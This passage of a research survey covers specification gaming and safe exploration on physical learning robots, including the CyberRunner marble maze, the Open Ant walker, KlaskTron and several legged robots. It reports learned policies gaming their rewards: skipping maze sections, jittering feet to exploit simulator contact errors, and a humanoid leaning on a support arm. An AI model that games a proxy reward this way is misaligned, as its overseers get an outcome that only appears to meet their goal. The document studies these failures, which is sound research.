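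The method required several chips and equipment to control their surroundings, on top of the weeks Thompson had already spent on the first population. Each test need not have taken longer, because the chips could all run at the same time. Gordon and Bentley give no figures for the extra generations or the equipment. The method would probably be much more expensive with robots, since each additional robot needs space, maintenance and someone to reset it after a fall.

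Testing on several units removes solutions that work on only one of them, but not exploits that work on all of them. If Thompson had left k₁ and k₂ equal, a plain connection would have received its undeserved score on all five chips, provided they shared the same kind of integrator. Five copies of Layzell's board in one room would all have been within range of signals from the same computers. Training on varied machines can therefore make an exploit more reliable by discarding the versions that depend on one machine.

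A search can also look for unusual physical behaviour on purpose. Gordon and Bentley describe how Adrian Stoica and colleagues scored some circuits in simulation and others on hardware, so that the results would work in both. Stoica's group also suggested the reverse, rewarding circuits that behave differently in the two. For robots, such a search might find exploits that no simulator contains, though it would also find many harmless simulator inaccuracies.

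### Which exploits should recur on other robots

The circuits suggest that whether an exploit recurs depends on where the things it needs are located.

| What the behaviour depended on | Example | What to expect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The score or its instruments | A plain connection that scored on Thompson's integrator | Recurs wherever laboratories share the score and instruments |
| A flaw in the score and a common feature of rooms | Radio signals from nearby computers | Recurs in many laboratories, sometimes with a different signal |
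| Physical details of one unit | The evolved oscillator that Whitley and colleagues copied to other chips | The copy often fails, but a new search may find another version |
| One laboratory's equipment | The oscilloscope that carried current | Rarely recurs |

Copying a policy to another robot tests whether one particular behaviour works there, while training a new policy on that robot tests whether the same reward leads to the same kind of exploit. If copies fail but retraining still produces the exploit, the flaw is in something the robots share, and only the details of the behaviour are tuned to each unit. If retraining produces the exploit on only one robot, swapping robots between rooms can show whether it depends on the machine or its surroundings.

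An exploit that depends on the room is also easy to miss altogether. Suppose a quarter of laboratories contain the necessary resource, and in those laboratories each run has a 10 percent chance of finding the exploit. A study of 40 runs in one randomly chosen laboratory would find it with probability

0.25 × (1 − 0.9⁴⁰) ≈ 0.25.

With four runs in each of ten laboratories, the probability is

1 − [1 − 0.25 × (1 − 0.9⁴)]¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

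If an exploit depends only on the shared reward and each run has a 10 percent chance of finding it, the probability that at least one run finds it is about 0.99, whether the runs take place in one laboratory or many. Spreading runs over many laboratories therefore helps mainly with exploits like the radio, which depended on its room, and only if the laboratories leave their rooms somewhat different.

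## The CyberRunner marble-maze robot and its shortcuts

CyberRunner is a robot built around a toy marble maze. While learning to play, it found ways to skip parts of the maze. Bi and D'Andrea built and trained it at ETH Zurich, and describe the work in *Sample-Efficient Learning to Solve a Real-World Labyrinth Game* (2023). The design is now public, so other laboratories could look for the same shortcuts on their own copies.

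### A toy, two motors and a camera

The toy is the BRIO Labyrinth, which has sold in the millions. A player turns two knobs to tilt the board and steers a steel ball along a printed line, between walls and past holes. The game is hard partly because the ball often sticks to the floor and walls, and the floor is slightly uneven. Two earlier teams had replaced the board with a simpler, smoother one, but Bi and D'Andrea kept the original. They replaced each knob with a motor and mounted a camera 20 centimetres above the board. They swapped the ball for a blue one of the same size and weight, which the camera could pick out more easily.

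Software processes 55 camera images per second to find the ball's position and the board's two tilt angles. The policy receives these numbers, the positions of five points on the path just ahead of the ball, and a small image of the 6-centimetre square around the ball, which shows nearby walls and holes. It then sets a speed for each motor.

The learning algorithm, DreamerV3, trains a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. The policy trains on play simulated by this model, so each minute on the real board supports a lot of practice. A separate network, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come from each situation. The robot kept playing while the networks trained and switched to the newest policy after each episode. Bi and D'Andrea also mirrored the recordings at random, which gave the algorithm four versions of the maze to learn from.

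### A reward for progress along the path

Bi and D'Andrea traced the printed line with a chain of waypoints. At each time step k, the software finds the point on this path nearest to the ball and measures its distance l(k) from the start. The reward is the change in that distance:

r(k) = l(k+1) − l(k).

Suppose the path is 300 centimetres long (all the distances here are invented). If the nearest point moves from 100 to 100.5 centimetres, the reward is 0.5, and if it moves back again, the reward is −0.5. Over a whole episode of K steps, everything in between cancels out:

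r(0) + r(1) + … + r(K−1) = l(K) − l(0).

This rules out the CoastRunners exploit, because rolling the ball in circles earns no net reward. Rewards for distance covered are common in robotics, and the Open Ant, a walking robot, also learns from one.

Suppose the path makes a detour between the 100 and 140 centimetre marks and returns to within a few centimetres of where the detour started. If the ball can cross that gap, the nearest point on the path jumps from 100 to 140 and the robot earns 40 in a single step. If the ball follows the detour at 0.5 centimetres per step, the robot earns the same 40 over 80 steps. From the 100 mark to the end of the maze, the robot earns a total of 200 by either route.

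The plain sum therefore gives no reason to skip. But DreamerV3 discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.997 per step, the 400 steps of the full route are worth

0.5 × (1 − 0.997⁴⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.997) ≈ 117.

The skip pays 40 at once and leaves 320 steps to go, so it is worth

40 + 0.997 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.997³²⁰) / (1 − 0.997) ≈ 143.

Holes make skipping the detour even more attractive. If the ball has a one in ten chance of falling into a hole at the end of the detour, the full route has an expected value of only about 108.

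A ball that skips part of the path follows only 260 of its 300 centimetres. If the true objective is the length of path followed, then in Skalse and colleagues' terms the shortcut raises the proxy return from 117 to 143 while lowering the true return.

A penalty for leaving the line would have discouraged such jumps. Bi and D'Andrea deliberately left it out because the fastest route does not always follow the line. For example, the finished policy bounced the ball off walls to redirect it. Omitting the penalty allowed the small departures they wanted, but it also allowed large ones.

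### Ending the episode at a skip

To discourage shortcuts, CyberRunner's developers ended the episode whenever the ball skipped part of the maze, just as when it fell into a hole, and set all future reward to zero. *Autonomous Droplet Navigation via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Anand and Kothare, 2026) explains that DreamerV3's world model also predicts whether an episode will continue. The model can therefore learn that a skip ends the episode, and the policy can learn from imagined play to avoid skips.

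Bi and D'Andrea do not state whether the robot still earns the reward for the jump itself. The calculation below, which is not theirs, shows why this matters. It uses the same invented maze and adds a longer skip, from the 100 mark to the 250 mark.

| What happens at a skip | Follow the path | Skip 40 cm | Skip 150 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play continues | 117 | 143 | 193 |
| Episode ends, jump rewarded | 117 | 40 | 150 |
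| Episode ends, jump not rewarded | 117 | 0 | 0 |

If the jump earns nothing, skipping is never worthwhile for a policy that can make any progress at all. If the jump does earn its reward, skipping pays whenever the jump is longer than the discounted distance that the policy could expect to cover by playing on. At 0.5 centimetres per step, that expectation can never exceed

0.5 / (1 − 0.997) ≈ 167 centimetres,

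however long the maze is, so any longer jump would pay.

Short jumps could also earn more reward early in training, when the ball soon falls into a hole. If the ball usually gets only 25 centimetres further before falling, a 40-centimetre jump is the better choice even though it ends the episode. The habit might disappear as the policy improves, or it might keep the robot from ever practising the rest of the maze. The final policy usually finished the maze, so the fix evidently worked well enough on this board. On a board with longer shortcuts, the same description in a methods section might not be enough to tell whether the reward works.

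A laboratory repeating the experiment would also need to know how the software detects a skip, which Bi and D'Andrea do not explain. The obvious test is whether l has increased by more than the ball could have rolled in 1/55 of a second. Any such threshold has to allow for errors in tracking the ball, and skips too short to exceed it would still earn a reward.

Anand and Kothare chose a stricter reward for a similar machine that steers a water droplet. At every step, the reward is reduced by a tenth of the droplet's distance from the path. If the droplet strays too far, the episode ends with a 1-point deduction. Their formula explicitly includes the reward for progress on the last step. On the marble maze, this reward would discourage useful corner-cutting as well as the skips.

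A designer can also make it physically impossible to skip parts of the maze. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) describes a simulated maze with walls too high for its two-legged robot to step over or lean past. Barriers would be easy to add to a BRIO board, but each laboratory would then have a slightly different maze, and the toy is appealing as a shared platform largely because anyone can buy the same one.

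### How strong the evidence for the shortcuts is

Bi and D'Andrea's paper gives the rule against skipping but does not describe the skips that led to it. Those were reported in the publicity in December 2023. Pasini (2023), in *ETH Zurich researchers created an AI robot that beats humans at labyrith*, reports that CyberRunner "naturally discovered shortcuts" and that the researchers had to forbid them. She does not say how many shortcuts there were, where they were on the board, how often the robot took them or how much time they saved.

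The training run in the paper apparently already included the rule, so the shortcuts probably appeared in earlier training that Bi and D'Andrea did not publish. They also had a simulated maze, but Pasini describes the shortcuts as something the robot discovered while playing, so they very likely happened on the real board. This is better evidence of specification gaming on a physical robot than the simulated claw, but it is still an anecdote, and nobody could use it to estimate how many of ten new runs would find a shortcut.

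Whether the shortcuts were a failure depends on what the designers wanted. Bi and D'Andrea write that their aim was to complete the maze as quickly as possible, and by that standard a skip is a good solution. Popular Science's *Watch an AI-leveraging robot beat humans in this classic maze puzzle game* presents the shortcuts similarly, as the robot "finding faults in the maze design itself". An engineer who wanted a robot to move balls across a factory floor would probably welcome such shortcuts.

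But Bi and D'Andrea also wanted to compare the robot with human players, and a time over part of the course isn't comparable to a time over all of it. They called skipping cheating and changed the rules to stop it, so the shortcuts count as specification gaming. That classification is weaker because they seem to have first stated the intended route clearly after the robot had departed from it. Researchers who decide what counts as cheating only after seeing the behaviour can call any surprise an exploit, or dismiss any exploit as ingenuity. On this machine, they could easily avoid the problem by listing, before training, the places the ball must pass and in what order. A second camera could then check the ball's route against the list without affecting the reward.

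### One run and two sets of results

The published experiment on the real board was a single run of one million time steps, or 5.05 hours of play. Someone put the ball back by hand after every episode. The final policy completed the maze in 38 of 50 trials and took 15.73 seconds on average when it succeeded. The best human time that Bi and D'Andrea knew of was 15.95 seconds.

The announcement later that year gave a longer training time (Pasini) and new times (The Next Web, *AI beats humans for the first time in physical skill game*, 2023).

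| | Paper | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps | 1 million | 1.2 million |
| Training time | 5.05 hours | 6.06 hours |
| Robot's time | 15.73 s (average) | 14.48 s |
| Best human time | 15.95 s | 15.41 s |
| Success rate | 76% | Not given |

The extra hour may explain the faster time, because Bi and D'Andrea had found that the policy kept improving beyond one million steps. It is unclear whether 14.48 seconds is an average or the robot's best attempt. The human record had also changed. The Next Web credits the 15.41 seconds to Lars Göran Danielsson, who set it in 2022, so the average in the 2023 paper was slower than the record at the time. The announced time beats Danielsson's by 6 percent.

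The robot's advantage was speed rather than reliability. Bi and D'Andrea cite a robot from the early 1990s that used a conventional controller, with no learning, and completed the unmodified game 75 percent of the time. Their policy steered the ball very close to some of the holes, and they attribute failed attempts to this "greediness". The reward helps explain this behavior, because a fall carries no separate penalty. The policy loses only the reward that the ball would have earned afterwards, so it has less to lose as the ball nears the end of the maze.

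Fifty trials put this policy's success rate between roughly 63 and 86 percent, but they don't show how a second training run would turn out. Bi and D'Andrea trained three versions of the method 16 times each, but only in simulation. Those 48 runs would have taken about 242 hours on the real board, or ten days without a break, and the researchers judged even a smaller comparison there too time-consuming.

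At first, a person had to put the ball back in the maze. In a recorded talk, AI Tinkerers' *CyberRunner*, a member of the project explains that Bi did not want to spend time engineering a return mechanism, and that the team added one when it prepared the design for release. CyberRunner's *Reload Mechanism* gives building instructions, which are still marked as unfinished. A light sensor detects the ball after it drops, and an electric plunger shoots it through a tube back to the start. With this mechanism, a laboratory could leave the robot to train overnight and complete several runs in a week.

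Training on the real board is also practical because a mistake by the policy only drops the marble into a tray. With so little to damage, CyberRunner is well suited to research on specification gaming but nearly useless for research on unsafe exploration.

### A $200 robot and who has rebuilt it

D'Andrea said in the announcement that anyone could now do cutting-edge AI research "for less than 200 dollars", and hoped that thousands of CyberRunners would one day learn in parallel around the world. That price cannot include the computer, since Bi and D'Andrea trained the policy on a workstation with two Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards, each of which cost several times as much as the robot. According to its documentation, CyberRunner now requires at least one RTX 2080 Super, an older and slower card, and the commercial software MATLAB. A university laboratory that already trains neural networks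 probably has all of this, but for a school or a hobbyist, the computer could easily be the largest expense.

The released robot also differs from the one in the paper. CyberRunner's *Hardware Setup* specifies a different motor model and a camera height of about 25 centimetres above the board instead of 20. Builders have to 3D-print the couplings between the motors and the shafts, and are advised to print spares in case they break. The original motors received speed commands, but CyberRunner's *Initial Configuration* sets the new ones to current control, in which the policy commands a turning force. Each builder also calibrates the camera and marks the positions of the blue stickers by hand.

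These changes don't necessarily make the robot worse, but they mean that the name "CyberRunner", a little like "Canton-S", can cover copies that differ. If a new copy failed to find the shortcuts, the cause could be the motors, the calibration, the rule against skipping or chance. Recording the parts and software version and running each copy several times would help narrow down the cause.

No independent group appears to have published a repeat of the marble result, with or without the shortcuts. The most similar machine is Anand and Kothare's droplet robot at Lehigh University, which uses a BRIO frame, the same model of camera, motors of the same brand and DreamerV3. They covered the board with a 3D-printed surface and a thin film of oil, and the policy learned to steer a drop of water along five short paths with success rates of 90 to 100 percent. A manually tuned conventional controller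 had success rates of no more than 20 percent. This is good evidence that another laboratory can build such a machine and train it on physical data alone. But steering a droplet is a different task with a different reward, so the experiment cannot confirm CyberRunner's speed or its exploit.

Lassahn's Hamburg master's thesis, *3D-Simulation und prototypischer Aufbau eines durch Reinforcement Learning gesteuerten Labyrinths* (2025), describes another motorized BRIO maze with its own simulator. So other laboratories have adopted the toy, but they have used it to build new machines rather than to check old results.

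### KlaskTron, a two-player successor

D'Andrea's institute has since released a robot for Klask, a more demanding game. Each player holds a magnet under a small table to move a striker on top, and tries to knock a ball into the opponent's goal. *KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) replaces both players' hands with motorized carriages. The parts cost less than $2,500, and assembly takes an estimated 20 hours.

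CyberRunner learned on the real board, while KlaskTron's policies learn in simulation by playing against earlier versions of themselves. A single graphics card can simulate 20 million steps in about 12 minutes. The real robot, at 50 commands per second, would take about 111 hours to run the same number of steps.

The first attempts to transfer policies from simulation to the real robot failed immediately. The simulated motors responded to commands in an idealized way, and the policies demanded movements that the real motors could not make. Ramachandran and colleagues had tried to prepare the policies for such differences with domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physical properties during training, but this did not help.

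They then recorded the real carriages moving in circles, diagonals and straight sweeps, and trained a small neural network to predict each carriage's next velocity from its last ten commands and velocities. The recordings total 12.5 minutes according to the main text, but about 23 according to the appendix. Policies trained with this network in place of the idealized motors worked on the real table without further training, even with randomization switched off.

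Ramachandran and colleagues conclude that an accurate model of the motors matters more for KlaskTron than broad randomization. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that it matters more than randomizing the properties they list, which are friction, bounciness and the mass of the ball. None of these describes how a motor responds to a command, so they varied the wrong properties for this problem. Anyone who uses heterogenization to make a result robust faces the same risk, because varying some conditions doesn't protect against the effects of a condition that wasn't varied.

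The transferred policy lost nine of ten games against a recreational human player. It often chose the right direction but missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres, partly because the striker lags behind the magnet when it changes direction. The hardware ran for more than 30 consecutive games without a failure. Two students also retrained the policy on different days and got players of "comparable competitive levels", though Ramachandran and colleagues give no scores for them. That is one more repetition on hardware than Bi and D'Andrea reported, but it tests variation between robots only if the students used different ones. A second KlaskTron might need its own recordings and motor model.

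KlaskTron so far illustrates a precaution against specification gaming but not a case of it. When the reward depended only on goals, the policies became passive, so Ramachandran and colleagues added smaller rewards for moving the ball towards the opponent's goal, staying close to the ball and making it move fast. An agent could collect some of these by batting the ball around without scoring. To prevent such reward hacking, they made the extra rewards shrink during training in proportion to exp(−t/N), where t is training time and N sets how quickly the rewards fade. The paper describes no run in which an agent exploited these rewards, and no run that kept them at full strength to test whether one would.

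## Exploration and wear on the Open Ant walking robot

A walking robot's mistakes while learning can overheat its motors and crack its legs, whereas a mistake by CyberRunner just drops a marble into a tray. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) describe a four-legged robot they designed to withstand such mistakes. They built it for researchers who have worked only in simulation, and have published the design, the software and a matching simulator.

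### A simulated benchmark made physical

The Open Ant is a physical version of the Gymnasium Ant, a simulated four-legged body that researchers commonly use to compare learning algorithms. The original would be hard to build because it stands 75 centimetres tall but weighs only 0.9 kilograms. The Open Ant is a third of the size and weighs 1.2 kilograms. It has a round 3D-printed body and four legs, each with one motor at the hip and one at the knee. It plugs into a wall socket for power and connects by USB to an ordinary computer that runs the learning algorithm. The parts cost about $2,200. A lighter version, the Physical Ant Lite, has motors with plastic gears and costs about $500.

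The policy receives 24 numbers, which describe the joints, the movement of the torso and the direction of the goal relative to the robot's heading. It outputs a target angle for each of the eight joints. The reward depends on the robot's position, which is not among the 24 numbers. A webcam on a tripod points down at the floor and tracks two printed markers, one on the robot's torso and one on the ground.

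In the simulated benchmark, the agent runs forward as fast as it can, and the program returns it to the start after each episode. A physical robot would soon walk out of the camera's view, and somebody would have to carry it back. Lupu and colleagues therefore had the robot walk back and forth across a circle with a radius of 30 centimetres. When the robot leaves the circle on the far side, the goal direction switches to point back to the centre, and learning continues without a break.

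### What the reward can and cannot be made to pay for

With **p**(t) for the robot's position at step t and **u**(t) for an arrow of length 1 in the goal direction, the reward is

r(t) = (**p**(t) − **p**(t−1)) · **u**(t).

The dot means only movement along the arrow counts. Moving 2 centimetres towards the goal earns 2, sideways earns 0, and backwards earns −2.

Lupu and colleagues do not examine how an agent might exploit this reward, so the following analysis is an addition to their work. As with CyberRunner's reward, the intermediate positions cancel out. As long as the arrow stays the same, the rewards from step 1 to step T add up to

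(**p**(T) − **p**(0)) · **u**.

A robot that rocks 2 centimetres forward and 2 centimetres back therefore gets no net reward, however fast it rocks. Discounting makes the total slightly positive, because each gain comes just before the matching loss. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, endless rocking has a return of 2/1.99, or about 1 centimetre. Walking steadily at 3 centimetres per second, with steps of 0.12 seconds, has a return of 0.36/0.01 = 36 centimetres.

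The robot also gains nothing by stepping back and forth over the edge of the circle. After the arrow turns, it points at the centre, at least 30 centimetres away, and it will not turn again until the robot leaves the circle beyond the centre. The Ant therefore has to walk more than 30 centimetres forward for each turn, whereas CyberRunner's ball could gain progress by crossing a gap in the path.

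The camera makes errors, but suppose it never misplaces the robot by more than E. The errors in the intermediate positions cancel too, leaving only those at the two ends, so tracking errors can add at most 2E between one turn of the arrow and the next. If E is 1 centimetre, the robot could gain at most 2 centimetres on a 60-centimetre crossing, or about 3 percent. It could gain that much on every crossing if the camera erred consistently at each side, but it would have to keep walking to do so.

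A reward based on estimated speed lacks this protection. If the estimate were always 1 centimetre per second too high, a motionless robot would receive reward for 48 metres of travel in 80 minutes.

The argument depends on the error staying bounded, but the ground marker in the Open Ant's reward channel might break that condition. If the software measures the robot's position relative to this marker, a leg or trailing cable that dragged the marker would look like movement of the robot. Lupu and colleagues do not report this happening. A laboratory could prevent it by gluing the marker to the floor out of the robot's reach.

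### Five trials per algorithm

Lupu and colleagues tested two algorithms. SARSA(λ) estimates how much reward each of eight prepared leg movements tends to bring in a given situation, and chooses one every half second. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains neural networks to set the joint angles directly, with a bonus for varied actions. Each algorithm learned from scratch in five trials of 80 minutes on the standard robot, and SAC did the same on the Lite.

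In all five SARSA trials, the robot was walking at 2 to 4 centimetres per second within about an hour. SAC also learned to walk in every trial on both robots. Lupu and colleagues show its speeds only in a graph, but note that the robot moved more than with SARSA. Five successes out of five are much better evidence of reliability than CyberRunner's single published run. However, the hour of learning does not include all the preparation for SARSA, because Lupu's team had first tried 100 combinations of settings in simulation, with ten runs of each, and kept the best.

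The only interruption in the SARSA trials was a broken leg, which the team repaired within ten minutes. Another caption in the paper places the same break in a SAC experiment. The SAC trials needed more stops because the robot kept getting tangled in its cables and someone had to free it. Since the robot walked further with SAC, tangles per metre would be a fairer comparison than tangles per trial.

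People outside the team have used the robot successfully. At a winter school in Malaysia, 20 participants in five teams worked for three days with robots that local university students had built. Assembly takes two to five hours once the parts have arrived. The participants had little experience with robots or reinforcement learning, yet every team trained a policy in simulation and got it to walk on the real robot. Their task was easier, since the robot only had to walk forward in separate episodes. These results are good evidence that other laboratories could adopt the Open Ant, but they don't show whether the copies behaved alike, because Lupu and colleagues give no speeds for the teams.

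### How the robot survives exploration

SAC begins with random actions to collect varied experience before it starts learning. The software's default was 5,000 random steps, or ten minutes. Lupu and colleagues cut this to 2,000 steps, or four minutes, partly to reduce wear on the robot. SARSA explores throughout, choosing a random movement 25.5 percent of the time. If that rate stays fixed, about 2,450 of the 9,600 choices in an 80-minute trial are random.

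The robot tolerates this mainly because its motors are large for its size. When two legs carry the weight, with the lower legs 45 degrees from vertical, each knee has to supply a torque of about

(1.2 × 9.81 / 2) × 0.16 × sin 45° ≈ 0.67 newton-metres.

Lupu and colleagues' calculation uses a motor with a rated torque of 0.82. The Lite is lighter and needs a torque of 0.54, but its motors are rated at 0.28, so it runs them at nearly twice their rating. The paper's parts list and torque calculation name different versions of the standard knee motor, so anyone building a copy should check which one they are getting.

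Joint limits keep the legs from hitting each other or the body. For SAC, the software confined each knee to a 20-degree range. This may have a drawback, because a robot that rolls onto its back can keep walking only if its knees can move through their full 140-degree range.

Parts still failed during development. The feet wore through, a hip cover fractured, leg housings cracked and plastic gears wore down. Vibration shook the power plug loose for moments at a time, which cut communication with the motors. The team strengthened the parts, put rubbery printed "socks" on the feet and wired the power directly to the control board. It is unclear how much exploration contributed to the leg breaking during a trial, because the leg was also missing a screw.

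Overheating was mostly a problem for the Lite, which repeatedly gave temperature warnings in early experiments. In a stress test, Lupu and colleagues loaded both robots so heavily that the joints could not move, and kept commanding the legs to push. One of the Lite's knee motors reached its 72°C limit and shut down after about 30 minutes. The standard robot kept running, and with metal heat sinks its motors stayed below their 80°C limit.

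*RealAnt* (Boney, Sainio and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier robot based on the same benchmark, built from about €350 of parts plus a €250 webcam. To protect its cheaper motors, the researchers halved the maximum torque and limited episodes to ten seconds, with about six seconds of rest in between for cooling. The robot learned to stand, turn and walk within 250 episodes, or about 40 minutes of experience, in three runs of each task.

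### Measuring harm on a robot that rarely breaks

These precautions are sensible for studying learning, but they hide the harm that researchers studying unsafe exploration would want to measure. If one algorithm slammed the legs into the floor a hundred times as often as another, both might still finish 80 minutes on a sturdy robot without a breakage and appear equally safe.

A laboratory could instead record strain that doesn't cause damage. The Open Ant's software can already read the load and temperature of each motor. The laboratory could count each second that a motor's load exceeds 0.28 newton-metres, the rating of the Lite's motors, as strain that a cheaper robot might not have withstood for long. It could measure wear on the feet by weighing the rubber socks before and after a trial.

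*System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026), a paper on a jumping bicycle robot, suggests other quantities to track. The robot's training episodes end if a wheel lands too fast, the motors' total mechanical power is too high, or a joint or motor reaches its limit. A robot as tough as the Open Ant could count such events without stopping. These events can be very frequent even when nothing visibly goes wrong. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* reports that a Unitree H1 humanoid broke its limits 10.04 times per second with a policy already trained to be safe. Filtering the commands reduced this to 0.80 times per second.

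The seconds before each fall are also worth recording. *SafeFall* (2025), which draws on hardware experiments with humanoids, points out that real falls usually have several causes at once, such as a drifting sensor and a push.

Boney and colleagues suggested giving the learner some of these measurements, including energy use and motor temperature, and penalizing it when a part breaks. This might well protect the robot, but it would make the measurements part of the proxy reward, so an agent could learn to reduce the measured harm while causing some other kind. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) contains a mild example. Its training method penalized a four-legged robot for touching the terrain with its shins but not with its feet. Hardware tests of three training runs per method, with 100 crossings of a step for each, suggested that the method had moved contact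 away from the shins rather than reducing contact with the lower legs overall. An owner may want exactly that, but recording only shin contact would have overstated the improvement.

### Safe learning on other physical robots

In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-kilogram four-legged robot to walk directly on hardware, in some cases with just eight minutes of raw training time. It fell between 6 and 43 times per run. The fastest policy reached 0.85 metres per second after 15 falls. In the run with only six falls, the robot learned to stand still instead of walking in any direction on command. A count of falls therefore means little without a measure of how well the robot did its task.

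The results also show that a simulator can predict harm badly. One version of the controller starts from a built-in trotting rhythm, which the policy adjusts. With this version, the simulated robot never fell during training. The real robot fell 38, 39 and 43 times in three runs, more than it did without the rhythm in the same tasks. The rhythm kept triggering a safety stop that protected the joints, and the stops led to many of the falls.

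Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, could not accept many falls, because their robot weighed 60 kilograms. Their method, ROGER, changes the weight given to speed in the reward as the robot tilts. With a₁ and a₂ for cautious estimates of its sideways and forward tilt, and a limit of about 10 degrees for each, the weight on speed is

1 − (a₁/10)² − (a₂/10)²,

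or zero if this is negative. The rest of the weight goes to penalties for tilting. At a sideways tilt of 5 degrees, speed still has a weight of 0.75, but at 10 degrees only the penalties count. In five trials of about an hour, the robot never fell, kept its tilt below the limit, and reached 0.3 metres per second. It walked with short, low steps.

The absence of falls is the most reliable of these results, because anyone watching could have confirmed it. The reward and penalties came from an Intel RealSense T265 tracking camera. Boney and colleagues had found that this model drifted badly when a small walking robot shook it. A heavy robot with a smooth gait may shake its camera much less, but an independent measurement of speed would have been useful.

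Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, started with a cautious policy from a simulator and let a learner improve on it. At each step, their method adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. If the total would exceed a fixed budget, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 1 and a cost so far of 0.3, the learner may act if the estimate is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8. They tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. On average over five runs, the trained policy earned about twice the reward of the cautious one, and the average cost stayed within its limit throughout.

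Wendl and colleagues prove that their method is safe with high probability if the starting policy is safe and the learner's model has reasonably accurate uncertainty estimates. These conditions are hard to check on a real machine. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that its experiments do not meet some of the assumptions behind its guarantees. Wendl and colleagues also argue that keeping cost separate from reward prevents agents from exploiting the reward in harmful ways. This works only for harms the designer has included in the cost, so a cost that covers only hitting a tyre would not protect a motor from overheating.

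| Study | Robot | Training runs on hardware | Harm during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boney and colleagues | RealAnt, 0.7 kg | 3 per task | No count | Walked after 40 minutes of experience |
| Bohlinger and colleagues | Four-legged, 12 kg | 7, in varying conditions | 6 to 43 falls per run | Up to 0.85 m/s |
| Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong | Four-legged, 60 kg | 5 | No falls | 0.3 m/s |
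| Wendl and colleagues | Race car | 5 | Average cost within its limit | About twice the starting reward |
| Lupu and colleagues | Open Ant, 1.2 kg | 5 per algorithm | One broken leg, some cable tangles | 0.02 to 0.04 m/s with SARSA |

These figures can't fairly rank the methods, because each team used a different robot and defined harm differently. Much of the research on safer training also still takes place in simulation. *SafeExplorer* (2026), for example, aims to make learning on physical robots safer, but all the falls it prevented were simulated.

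### Worn feet, dust and different computers

Exploration on the Open Ant also changed the robot and the floor. Before the robot had socks, learning gradually wore holes in its feet. Walking on a fibreboard floor produced a fine dust, which built up and altered the friction under the feet. Policies tested late in a trial therefore ran under slightly different physical conditions from earlier ones, so a change in speed could come from learning, wear or dust.

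Laboratories could distinguish changes in the policy from changes in the robot or floor by saving an early policy and running it again at the end of the trial. If the robot now walks more slowly with the saved policy, the robot or floor must have changed, because the policy has not. Worm laboratories similarly thaw frozen stock to recover an earlier form of the animal.

Lupu and colleagues observed that learning performance can also vary with the computer. Each SAC step lasts 0.12 seconds, including the time the computer takes to choose an action. The software keeps the step length fixed by adjusting the wait between sending a command and reading the sensors. In an invented example, if choosing an action takes 20 milliseconds, the software can read the sensors about 100 milliseconds after the command. On a slower computer that needs 60 milliseconds to choose, it reads them after only about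 60, when the legs have moved less. Lupu and colleagues ran SARSA on a desktop and SAC on a laptop, so their trials are not a clean comparison of the two algorithms. A laboratory that repeats their work needs to keep careful records of both its computer and its motors.

In occasional runs, both in simulation and on the robot, performance also dropped almost to zero and later recovered, for reasons that remain unexplained. These drops are not reward hacking, because the proxy reward itself collapsed. One happened in simulation after about 40 hours of learning, which is 30 times as long as one of the hardware trials, so some failures may not appear in short trials.

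### Simulator exploits and changed rankings

Early policies that Lupu and colleagues trained in simulation jittered the robot's feet very rapidly, which made the simulated robot slide forward and earn a high reward. The physical robot could not move this way. The policies had exploited errors in how the simulator handled contact between foot and floor. The reward measured progress in the simulator, which was a proxy for the true objective of walking on the real machine. Boney and colleagues had a similar problem with RealAnt. They used PyBullet, one of their two simulators, only for the walking task because their learners exploited its instabilities.

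Lupu and colleagues fixed the jitter by changing how soft and springy the simulated contact was, until rapid leg movements no longer made the robot slide. They also made the simulated motors respond more slowly. They then trained policies with SAC (2,304 according to the main text, 6,912 according to the supplement) and chose ten whose simulated speeds were spread evenly from 13 to 23 centimetres per second. Each ran on the real robot for ten minutes without further training.

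All ten policies walked in the right direction, but their ranking changed. The fastest in simulation came sixth on the robot. With ten policies spread evenly over 10 centimetres per second, neighbours differ by about 1.1 centimetres per second, so at least one of the five that overtook it had been 5.5 centimetres per second slower in simulation. That is a large error for anyone picking the best policy by simulated speed.

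The evidence is still limited because each policy apparently had only one ten-minute test. Some of the slower policies also kept tangling the robot in its cables. Since nobody intervened, an early tangle could have greatly lowered a policy's score, so repeating the tests with a better cable arrangement might restore some of the original order.

Lupu and colleagues conclude that learning directly on hardware avoids exploits like the jitter, because the agent learns from real physics. This is correct for simulator errors, since an agent that never trains in a simulator cannot learn to exploit its errors. But learning on hardware does not correct a flawed reward. Layzell's circuits, for example, earned a high score by picking up radio signals.

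The same thing happened with a small walking humanoid in *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025). A robot arm holds the humanoid by elastic ropes while it walks on a treadmill. The treadmill adjusts to the humanoid's pace, and the reward depends on how close the treadmill's speed is to a target. Normally the arm sinks by 2 centimetres during training, so that it gradually stops supporting the humanoid's weight. In one comparison, the arm stayed at its higher position, and the reward rose very quickly because the humanoid was using the support. The reward collapsed when Hu and colleagues tested the humanoid with the arm 2 centimetres lower.

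The paper attributes the collapse to the difference between training and testing conditions, and the humanoid may never have had to learn to balance. The result still fits the definition of reward hacking, because the proxy reward was high even though the humanoid could not walk well with less support, and the reward did not distinguish between walking and walking with help. Testing the humanoid under conditions that the training reward had never covered exposed the problem. The result held on average over three runs. The humanoid had first learned to walk in simulation, but the further training in this comparison took place on the real robot.

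## Copies of the ROBEL and TriFinger robots compared

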